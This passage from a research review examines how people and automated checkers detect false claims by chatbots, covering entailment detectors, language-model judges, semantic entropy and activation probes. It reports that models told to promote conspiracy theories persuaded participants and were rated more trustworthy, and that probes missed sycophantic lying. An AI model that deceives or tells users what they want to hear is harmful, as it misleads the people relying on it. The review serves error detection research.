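| Liao and Sundar | Sent one question, rated the reply and could click to verify | Trust, and not checking |
| Yazan and colleagues | Answered questions with a live chatbot and the open web | Not checking, and checking badly |

Researchers can control which errors people see by showing every participant the same prepared reply. But participants don't need the answer and lose nothing by believing it, so they may read less carefully than a customer deciding whether to buy a ticket. On the other hand, asking participants how accurate a reply is suggests that it might be inaccurate, a warning few people get when they use a chatbot at home.

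Some of the procedures also made people more careful than usual. Pak and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had answered correctly, so the students soon learned that the chatbot made mistakes. Yazan and colleagues paid a small reward for accuracy and removed participants who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to exclude people who make no effort, but people who rely heavily on the chatbot would also agree quickly with everything, so the experiment may understate how often people accept wrong answers.

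The error rates in these experiments are also unrealistically high. The chatbot was wrong 30% of the time in one experiment, half the time in another and every time in a third, while OpenAI found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies. People who see errors only occasionally have less reason to stay alert. Pak and colleagues mention the "lumberjack effect" from automation research, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As an automated system becomes more reliable, people depend on it more, and its rare failures do more damage. Readers could therefore catch a smaller share of false claims as chatbots make fewer of them.

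*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans that used live conversations, the closest setting to real use. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. The experiments show whether people can tell, during a conversation, that a chatbot is misleading them. They don't measure how people respond to accidental errors, because the false claims were deliberate.

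On average, the models substantially raised belief in the theories when they argued for them and substantially lowered it when they argued against them, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who talked to the misleading version rated it more informative and collaborative than other participants rated the accurate version, and they reported greater trust in AI. Truth did have some advantages. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory, and those conversations improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the misleading ones had little effect on the posts. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversation.

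## Why do automatic checks against evidence miss false claims?

Because readers check so few claims, developers also use detectors, programs that compare a reply with evidence and label it as supported or unsupported. The comparison is hard because a false claim can share nearly all its words with the text that refutes it. True claims also far outnumber false ones, so a detector can score well while missing almost all the false ones.

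### Three designs and one false sentence

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) includes this reply from an early knowledge-grounded chatbot: "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." The first sentence is false because the source describes coffee as slightly acidic. The second is supported, since the source says coffee has a stimulating effect due to its caffeine.

An entailment model takes the source and the reply together and estimates how likely the source is to imply the reply, contradict it or do neither. Researchers train these models on pairs of texts that people have labelled. The correct verdict for the coffee reply is "contradicts". But the model gives one verdict for the whole reply, and most of the reply's words also appear in the source, so the verdict depends on how much weight the model gives to the word "very".

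Q², the method that Honovich and colleagues developed, turns the reply into questions:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "coffee".
2. A language model writes a question that the phrase answers. For "coffee", it wrote "What is very acidic?"
3. A second model looks for the answer in the source and can report that there is none.
4. An entailment model compares the two answers, so that "LA" can match "Los Angeles". A match scores 1, while a contradiction or a missing answer scores 0. Unclear cases get a score based on shared words.
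5. The average over all questions is the score for the reply.

The source describes nothing as very acidic, so this question correctly scored 0. But suppose the second sentence led to two more questions, and the source answered both. The reply would then average 0.67 and pass, because Honovich and colleagues treat only scores of 0.5 or below as inconsistent.

The third design judges each claim separately. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had a language model split a reply into short claims, here "Coffee is very acidic" and "Coffee has stimulating effects on humans". For each claim, a search program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model reads them and answers "True or False?" The score is

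supported claims / all claims

which would be 50% for the coffee reply. SAFE, a later method that Bang and colleagues describe, also splits the reply but looks for evidence with Google.

The first two designs usually compare a reply with the chatbot's own source, so they would pass a reply that repeats an error in that source. FActScore and SAFE find their own evidence and could catch the error if the search returns a more accurate page.

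### A detector trained on artificial errors

Training a detector takes many examples of inconsistent replies, and in 2021 few existed for conversations. Santhanam and colleagues therefore built a dataset called Conv-FEVER from Wizard of Wikipedia. They assumed that the 68,957 human replies were consistent with their sources, and made nearly 319,000 inconsistent examples in three ways:

- Random pairing replaced the reply or the source with one from another conversation.
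- Negation reversed a statement, so that restrictions on the internet "weren't lifted" in 1995.
- Entity swapping changed a name or date. In one example, the source's 1995 became 1971 and no longer matched the reply.

They trained BERT, a small language model, first on written claims paired with Wikipedia evidence and then on these examples. They tested it on the 584 GPT-2 replies labelled by their internal annotators. The detector had an F1 score of 88.0 on consistent replies but caught only 4.6% of the inconsistent ones. An entailment model caught 93.0% of the inconsistent replies, but only 31.6% of the replies it flagged were inconsistent.

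The paper counts 82 of the 584 replies as inconsistent, but the published scores fit 129 instead. Perhaps the scoring treated replies rated exactly at the midpoint as inconsistent. With 129, the scores correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Inconsistent replies caught, of 129 | Consistent replies flagged, of 455 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-FEVER | 6 | 1 | 79% |
| FactCC | 53 | 123 | 66% |
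| Entailment model | 120 | 259 | 54% |
| Calling every reply consistent | 0 | 0 | 78% |

The program in the last row flags no replies as inconsistent, yet it is more accurate than two of the detectors and only one point less accurate than the third. Its F1 score on consistent replies would be 87.6, almost the same as Conv-FEVER's. If only 82 replies were inconsistent, it would be 86% accurate.

FactCC is an older detector for summaries, trained on similar artificial errors. It caught more inconsistent replies than Conv-FEVER, but mostly because it flagged more replies. Only 30% of the replies it flagged were inconsistent, compared with 22% if it had flagged replies at random.

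The artificial errors are probably part of the problem. A randomly paired reply is usually off topic, while GPT-2 tends to add a plausible detail on the right topic. The detector's results on the crowdworkers' labels fit this explanation. Its average F1 score on inconsistent replies was 13 when GPT-2 was given the wizard's own sentence, 28 with the nearest sentence and 35 with a retrieved passage. Irrelevant passages produce mismatches that resemble random pairing. But F1 also tends to rise when inconsistent replies are more common, as they were with poor sources, so this evidence is weak.

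The examples labelled consistent may have done more harm. Dziri and colleagues found unsupported material in most of the wizards' replies, yet Conv-FEVER labels them all consistent. A detector trained on them learns to accept unsupported material, which would explain why this one passed 577 of the 584 replies.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Balanced accuracy averages the share of inconsistent replies that a detector catches and the share of consistent replies that it passes, so a detector that calls every reply consistent scores only 50%. Conv-FEVER scores 52% and the entailment model 68%.

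Even balanced accuracy doesn't show how often an alarm is correct, because that also depends on how common errors are. If a share r of claims are false, and the detector flags a share h of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If 22% of claims are false, 72% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are false, it flags nine false claims and 99 true ones in every 1,000, so only 8% of its flags are correct. A detector therefore becomes less useful as chatbots improve, unless it also flags fewer true claims.

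Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 600 replies, half of them inconsistent. It labelled 77.3% of the replies correctly, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model alone, and 73% of the replies it flagged as inconsistent actually were. If only a fifth of the replies had been inconsistent, about 40% of its flags would have been correct.

### What the best methods could do in 2022

*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 detection methods on 11 datasets of summaries, conversations, paraphrases and written claims. It rated each method by AUC, the probability, as a percentage, that a detector scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. An AUC of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect.

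On the nine datasets that allowed a fair comparison, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters averaged 81.5. SummaC, which compares two texts sentence by sentence, averaged 81.4, and a version of Q² rebuilt with larger models averaged 80.7. No other method in this comparison scored above 72.2. Averaging the scores of these three methods raised the result to 86.0, so they evidently made different mistakes. A smaller version of the entailment model scored 76.8, so size also helped.

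Opinions mixed with facts caused false alarms. One chatbot reply said "I love Pecan pie" and then correctly listed what people serve with it. Santhanam and colleagues' entailment models labeled the reply "not enough information", since no source can confirm that the chatbot loves pie. Q² discards questions about "I" and "you", but it still generated the question "What is purple?" from a reply that called purple "my favorite color". In *TRUE*, personal statements like these caused errors in 10 of the 62 conversational replies examined.

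Checks also made the opposite mistake, accepting false claims because they shared many words with the source. One reply states that French cuisine influenced Italian cuisine, while its source states the reverse in nearly the same words. Another calls "philately" a French word, though its source explains that it is the English version of a French word. All three of the best methods missed the second error. A simple count of shared words scored 86.4 on one dataset of chatbot replies, higher than any of the three best methods, because unsupported replies there used noticeably different words from their sources. The same count scored 51.1 on paraphrases that researchers had altered by swapping words.

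All three methods also performed worse once the source exceeded about 200 words, and most web pages are much longer than that.

Some of the apparent mistakes were correct verdicts. Of 80 examples that all three methods seemed to get wrong, 35 had incorrect human labels, compared with 10 of 100 in a random sample. A test's labels are therefore least reliable on its hardest examples.

### Evidence that never reaches the checker

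A detector that searches for evidence can also miss false claims because it checks too little text. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims in biographies by the search-based chatbot Perplexity. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence, but a person had to read the whole page to find seven others. For example, Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's films. Neither her page nor the film's mentions the other, which is evidence against the claim, but no sentence says that she wasn't in it.

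A detector that reads only short search extracts cannot tell whether a fact it doesn't find is missing from the whole page or just from the extract. If it rejects every claim it can't find, it will flag many true ones, but if it accepts them, it will miss fabricated ones. Fan and colleagues reduced this problem in HalluHard by having the judge open whole documents.

Splitting a reply into separate claims can remove the words that make it false. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. A poor split might produce "Air Canada offers a reduced bereavement fare" and "Customers can apply for it", which are both true because "after travelling" is missing. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) deals with this by rechecking each retrieved extract against the full claim. The opposite mistake is splitting too little. An error analysis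 in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system sometimes left a statement with several parts whole and accepted it with evidence for only some of them.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into smaller ones improved results only when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. When the researchers repeated the same evidence for every smaller claim, splitting did not improve results on two of their datasets. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the findings on splitting as mixed.

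In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues tested seven specially trained detectors on both whole summaries and separate claims. Four had higher average balanced accuracy with separate claims, and three with whole summaries.

### Checkers with the same mistaken beliefs

A language model that checks claims from memory may have learned the same errors as the model that wrote the claims. In Min and colleagues' study, people checked claims in biographies from three systems against Wikipedia, and then ChatGPT judged the same claims with and without retrieved passages. The table gives the share of claims that people, and ChatGPT in each condition, rated as supported.

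| System that wrote the biographies | People | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it accepted 90% of its own and 82% of those from InstructGPT, a related model from the same company. It accepted the smallest share from Perplexity, the most accurate of the three. Shared beliefs can explain this order, whereas a general tendency to answer "True" can't, because InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory while Perplexity searched the web. Another possible reason is that Perplexity's search results contained obscure facts that ChatGPT did not recognize.

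Retrieved passages corrected most of the overestimate, but most of ChatGPT's remaining errors still came from accepting unsupported claims. Like a chatbot's source, a retrieved passage influences the answer but does not determine it.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found a milder bias of this kind in a newer experiment. Language models turned facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some facts were real, and others had false names or dates swapped in. Another language model, Kimi K3, judged whether the sentences matched the input. It scored them higher than people did, by 0.35 points out of 5 when the input was true and 0.16 when it was false. Shared beliefs may not be the reason, because Kimi K3 could not reliably tell which sentences were based on false input.

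### How well detectors work now

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest scores for recent detectors. It contains 660 summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which 11 annotators marked the unsupported parts. The 12 detectors tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

This result is weak evidence of how detectors perform on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which popular detectors often disagreed. When two detectors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such cases must be 50%. Choosing passages this way therefore pulled the scores of the detectors used in the selection toward chance. But detectors not used in the selection also scored below 60%, so the cases do seem difficult.

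Human annotators found them difficult too. In the first round, their agreement was sometimes as low as zero on Krippendorff's alpha. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.75 for telling clearly consistent summaries from clearly bad ones. Agreement was low for "benign" additions, which are true or reasonable but not supported by the passage.

Tamber and colleagues later tested detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets, leaving out FaithBench's benign and doubtful cases. GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy, at 77.4%. On FaithBench alone, the best result was 68.8%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. When o3-mini was also given nine other summaries of the same article with the annotators' comments, its score rose to 84.0%. It then caught 322 of 396 clearly bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries, whose additions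 were unsupported but acceptable to readers. The method requires people to annotate other summaries of each article first, which is practical for a benchmark but not for a live chatbot.

A detector may also perform worse when the questions change. In *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), 13 teams competed to detect false or unsupported answers to Arabic questions. The best AUC was 77.2 on new questions and 76.7 on answers from new language models. The winner on new questions had scored 94.1 on the development data, which included easier questions, while the final test used only questions chosen because they often lead models to hallucinate.

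The organizers barred retrieval and limited models to 13 billion parameters, so these scores do not show how well a large model with good evidence would do. A separate task gives some indication, because its systems received six possible answers, one of them correct, either before or after they judged whether a chatbot's answer was false. Receiving the options first raised the teams' average combined score for detection and answer selection by about 4 points on Islamic knowledge and 10 on general knowledge.

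### Language models as judges

Many developers now have a language model judge a reply, given the source and written instructions. Kochelka and colleagues compared several such judges with human ratings of faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. They used 540 texts to refine the instructions and 108 new ones as a further test. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, counts large disagreements more heavily and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

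| Judge | Kappa, first 540 texts | Kappa, 108 new texts | Same rating as people, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

The first three judges are reasonably reliable, and on the larger sample nearly nine in ten of their ratings were within one point of the human rating. DeepSeek did much worse on new texts, although the researchers had refined the instructions with DeepSeek itself. False input appeared to lower the tested models' faithfulness by 0.18 points in DeepSeek's ratings and by 0.05 in Kimi K3's. A researcher who used only DeepSeek could have mistaken the judge's bias for a weakness in the models.

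Other recent checks also show large differences between judges. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), one person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84% of human-level agreement. This is the judge's kappa with people divided by people's kappa with each other, not the judge's accuracy. If two people agreed at a kappa of 0.70, the judge would agree with them at about 0.59.

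### Where checks work well

Checks are most reliable when the answer is short and the facts are well known. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged 100 answers to trivia questions and agreed with the majority of five doctoral students on 99. The other answer contained "I don't know", which the model classified as a refusal and the students marked as wrong. Benchmarks of short questions involve a similar task, so judge errors are unlikely to distort their scores much unless wrong answers are very rare.

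Judges also do well when the evidence is limited and complete. *SimXAI* (2026) tested chatbots that explain the output of a software tool, and a language model agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether the replies matched that output. The judge didn't need to search because the tool's output was the only evidence. Checking a company chatbot that answers only from a short written policy is a similar task.

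An average score can be more accurate than the individual judgments behind it. Suppose 40 of 100 claims are unsupported, and a detector misses 15 of them but wrongly flags 15 of the other 60. Its estimate of 40% unsupported is correct, even though it missed more than a third of the unsupported claims. Min and colleagues' best automatic estimates came within two points of the human scores for InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, partly because errors cancelled out in this way. But no single method was best for all three, and the one that worked for InstructGPT and ChatGPT gave a score ten points too low for Perplexity.

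Arithmetic claims are easier still to check, because a program can calculate the answer instead of estimating whether one sentence implies another. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which looks up figures in companies' financial filings and passes the claim to a logic solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. But a solver can still accept an accurate claim that misleads readers, such as one that a company's profit doubled, without mentioning that the previous year was unusually bad.

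## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal its false claims?

The checks described so far compare a claim with evidence. Without evidence, a developer can look for signs that the model was guessing. In the example of the two companies, the model gave the famous company's founding year a probability of 93% and the obscure company's wrong year only 7%. A program that detected this difference could warn the reader without knowing the right year, but it would miss false claims that the model had learned as firmly as true ones.

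### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask for a probability along with the answer. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions ranged from calculations to the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The researchers graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score:

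Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer with 95% confidence contributes 0.90, while the same answer with 30% confidence contributes 0.09. Someone who picks one of four options at random and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mainly because it assigned high confidence to wrong answers about physical scenes and the wording of books.

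A model's stated confidence may match its accuracy on one kind of question but not on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values off charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 84.3%. In a harder test, the models searched a folder of financial documents for the answer, much as a knowledge-grounded chatbot might. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence in this test whether they were right or wrong.

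Models can also misjudge their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10% of the conjectures. This is only indirect evidence, because forecasting success on a research problem is a different task from judging a factual claim.

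Small models' stated confidence is nearly useless for spotting their false claims. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A program can score each token in a sentence by the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p. In the example of the two companies, the famous company's year scores 0.07 and the obscure company's wrong year scores 2.66. The program then scores the sentence by either the average of its token scores or the highest one, which belongs to the least likely token.

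Low token probability is an imperfect sign of a false claim because a token can be unlikely for harmless reasons. For example, a model may assign a high probability to one year but split the probability for the verb between "founded" and "started". The method is also harder to use with many commercial chatbots because they don't provide token probabilities.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) got around the second problem by comparing a reply with 20 more replies to the same request. If the model has learned a fact well, the new replies should repeat it, whereas guesses should differ. In the most accurate of the five comparison methods tested, a language model checks whether each new reply supports a given sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 replies fail to support the sentence, it scores 0.75.

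To test the method, they had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained something false. The measure in the table is roughly the percentage of flagged sentences that do contain something false, averaged over stricter and looser detector settings.

| Method | Score for finding false sentences |
|---|---|
| Flagging at random | 73.0 |
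| LLaMA's token probabilities for GPT-3's text | 74.0 to 80.9 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 80.7 to 87.5 |
| Comparing 20 replies | 93.4 |

A harder task was to find wholly false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Random flagging scored 29.7, and comparing replies scored 53.2. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 replies with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3. Where evidence existed, using it therefore worked better than comparing replies, and it did not require 20 extra replies.

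### Semantic entropy

Replies can differ in wording while agreeing in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues addressed this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by grouping answers before comparing them. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. A language model decides whether the implication holds. The semantic entropy of a question x is then

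SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. Developers can calculate that probability from the token probabilities or, without access to them, use the share of sampled answers in each group.

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the obscure company ten times. If five answers say 1998 and five say 2001, the entropy is

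−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5) = 0.69 nats

If a model answers the same question ten times and gives ten different years, the entropy of its answers is 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A split of nine to one gives 0.33. Ten identical answers give −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether they are right or wrong, so entropy does not reveal the false claim if the model says 1998 every time.

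The number also measures the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole, not about any one answer. An even split between the correct year and a wrong one gives 0.69 too, so the number can't be used to tell which year is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. They measured performance by AUC, which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 being chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The grouping sometimes went wrong. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method wrongly counted this difference as uncertainty.

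The researchers withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because models that could read them made too few errors to study. The results are therefore about recall from memory. Knowledge-grounded chatbots pose a further problem, because if the retrieved page is wrong, all ten samples draw on it and will probably agree.

### Errors that survive rewording

The zero-entropy case matters more when more errors are consistent. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested the consistency of answers from 16 older open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text, and recorded which answers changed. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when individual answers change but overall accuracy stays about the same.

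On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, and their accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts. But Llama 2 changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama 3. Judged by accuracy alone, the two models look equally unreliable, although Llama 3's errors were far more often the same each time.

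The researchers call an answer consistent if two randomly chosen prompts produce it at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built from popular misconceptions, were consistent, while those on Med-HALT were largely random. A correct answer that changes with the prompt also counts as random, since the next user may word the question differently.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested four uncertainty-based detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three of the benchmarks. The detectors' average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper's conclusion that such detectors detect consistency and not correctness is a little too strong, because half of the tests for correctness did find a difference,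 and a significance test doesn't show how large a difference is. But the TruthfulQA result is what one would expect if the errors there are mostly consistent.

Adding retrieval from Wikipedia made more answers consistently right. It also turned some consistent errors into inconsistent ones, because a reworded question often retrieved a different document. This inconsistency is a nuisance for users, but it could help with detecting errors. Repeating the search with several wordings might expose an error that ten answers generated from a single page would not reveal.

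### Confident errors and admitted doubt

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers have mixed up confident errors with replies that express doubt. Their definition of "hallucination" covers only confident errors, since a reader who sees "I'm not sure" has been warned.

One study examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting it as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Another 15% of the papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge to correct its errors, but most of these had not tested whether rewording the question would be enough.

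Kim and colleagues use rewording to classify errors. They start with a question that the model gets wrong, then ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings, none of which adds a hint. The question gets one of three labels:

- If any variation produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", named after the Moses illusion.
- If none does, but the model expresses doubt at least once, the label is "expressed uncertainty".
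- If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation".

This use of "confabulation" is nearly the opposite of Farquhar's, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The table shows how the three sets of terms apply to ten answers. (Farquhar and colleagues vary only the random seed, Ganesh and colleagues the prompt, and Kim and colleagues both the prompt and the decoding.)

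| Ten answers | Entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Ganesh and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five right, five with one wrong answer | 0.69 | Confabulation | Randomness | Semantic illusion |
| Ten different wrong answers | 2.30 | Confabulation | Randomness | Confabulation |
| One wrong answer ten times | 0 | Not a confabulation | Persistent error | Confabulation |

The experiment tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia questions without a source. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. Thus, for most confabulations, the models would have expressed uncertainty if the prompt had invited it. Moon found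 a similar effect when small models had an explicit option to abstain.

The team then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions. Seven of the detectors rely on uncertainty, and these are their average results:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score, no invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
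| Errors missed, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Detector's score, doubt invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, doubt invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure because it is not hallucination by their definition. However, a question gets this label if even one of its variations drew an "I don't know", even if the model answered the original wording with full confidence. The share of these questions rose from 2% to 32% only after the invitation, so most of them probably had a confident wrong answer at first, which a detector should flag.

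Confabulations were the hardest errors to detect, but this was clear only when the labelling included the invitation to decline. Without it, the seven detectors missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions, perhaps because many confabulations vary from one wrong answer to another. The full set of 14 methods did about six points worse on confabulations. With the invitation, the remaining confabulations are errors the model maintains even when it may decline, and the detectors missed half of them. These are rare, though. Of every 100 wrong answers, the detectors missed about two confabulations and 23 semantic illusions. Results also varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points.

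The gap is clearer in correction. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which is still low for methods meant to provide the missing fact.

The third finding is that performance varied with how a method measures uncertainty. Methods based on the model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no such wording. Methods that compare the meanings of several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. Methods based on the model's internal activity were best at detecting confabulations and, among the uncertainty-based methods, best at correcting them. Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to two groups, so this finding is tentative.

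One weakness of the labels is that they depend on how many variations the researchers try. More variations can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and find that the labels are fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. But a lucky guess also counts as a right answer. In the obscure company example, the model gave the true year a probability of 3%. If it drew a fresh year for each of 30 paraphrases, the chance that it would produce the true year at least once would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, and the error would then count as accessible knowledge. In the experiment, models got the typical semantic illusion right in only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases, so some of these may have been guesses. The models were also small, and the questions came without a source, so the percentages may not apply to a large chatbot that searches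 the web.

### Do probes of internal activity transfer?

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. It needs only one reply, so it takes much less computation than sampling ten or 20. But researchers have to train it on answers already marked right or wrong, and it may learn a shortcut that works only for those questions, such as associating long answers with errors. The simple probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested scored 0.687 and did worse on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on.

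Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed their training data to remove such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers received each word equally often, so the length or style of an answer gave nothing away. They trained the probes only on TriviaQA and then tested them on two other question sets:

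| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The probes did better than ordinary ones in five of the six tests on new questions, which suggests that shortcuts were part of the problem. But they still missed many errors and raised many false alarms. Results were weakest on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, where a warning would be most useful. Bhandari and colleagues point out that models often asked for clarification on PopQA and that automatic marking counted these requests as wrong answers, so the true scores may be somewhat different.

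Transfer was even worse in an experiment on "hallucination neurons", a tiny share of a model's components whose activity predicts its errors. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six subjects in five open models. The average AUC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others, not far above chance. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that each subject involves different neurons. But the subjects also involved different tasks, including judging the tone of financial news and finding flaws in code, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. A classifier might transfer better between subjects with similar tasks, such as answering history and geography questions.

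How well a probe detects falsehoods depends on the kind of falsehood as well as the subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on all the types, including sycophantic lying, did work. Developers who want to catch the false claims that models make under pressure from users therefore need to include examples in the probe's training data.

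Probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by probing a second, open model as it reads the text, so the method can check replies from any system. After training on one collection of source-based texts, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another collection, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The training texts contained no dialogue, so adding chatbot conversations might raise the dialogue score. They did contain summaries, but scores on summaries still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 when the summaries came from a new collection.
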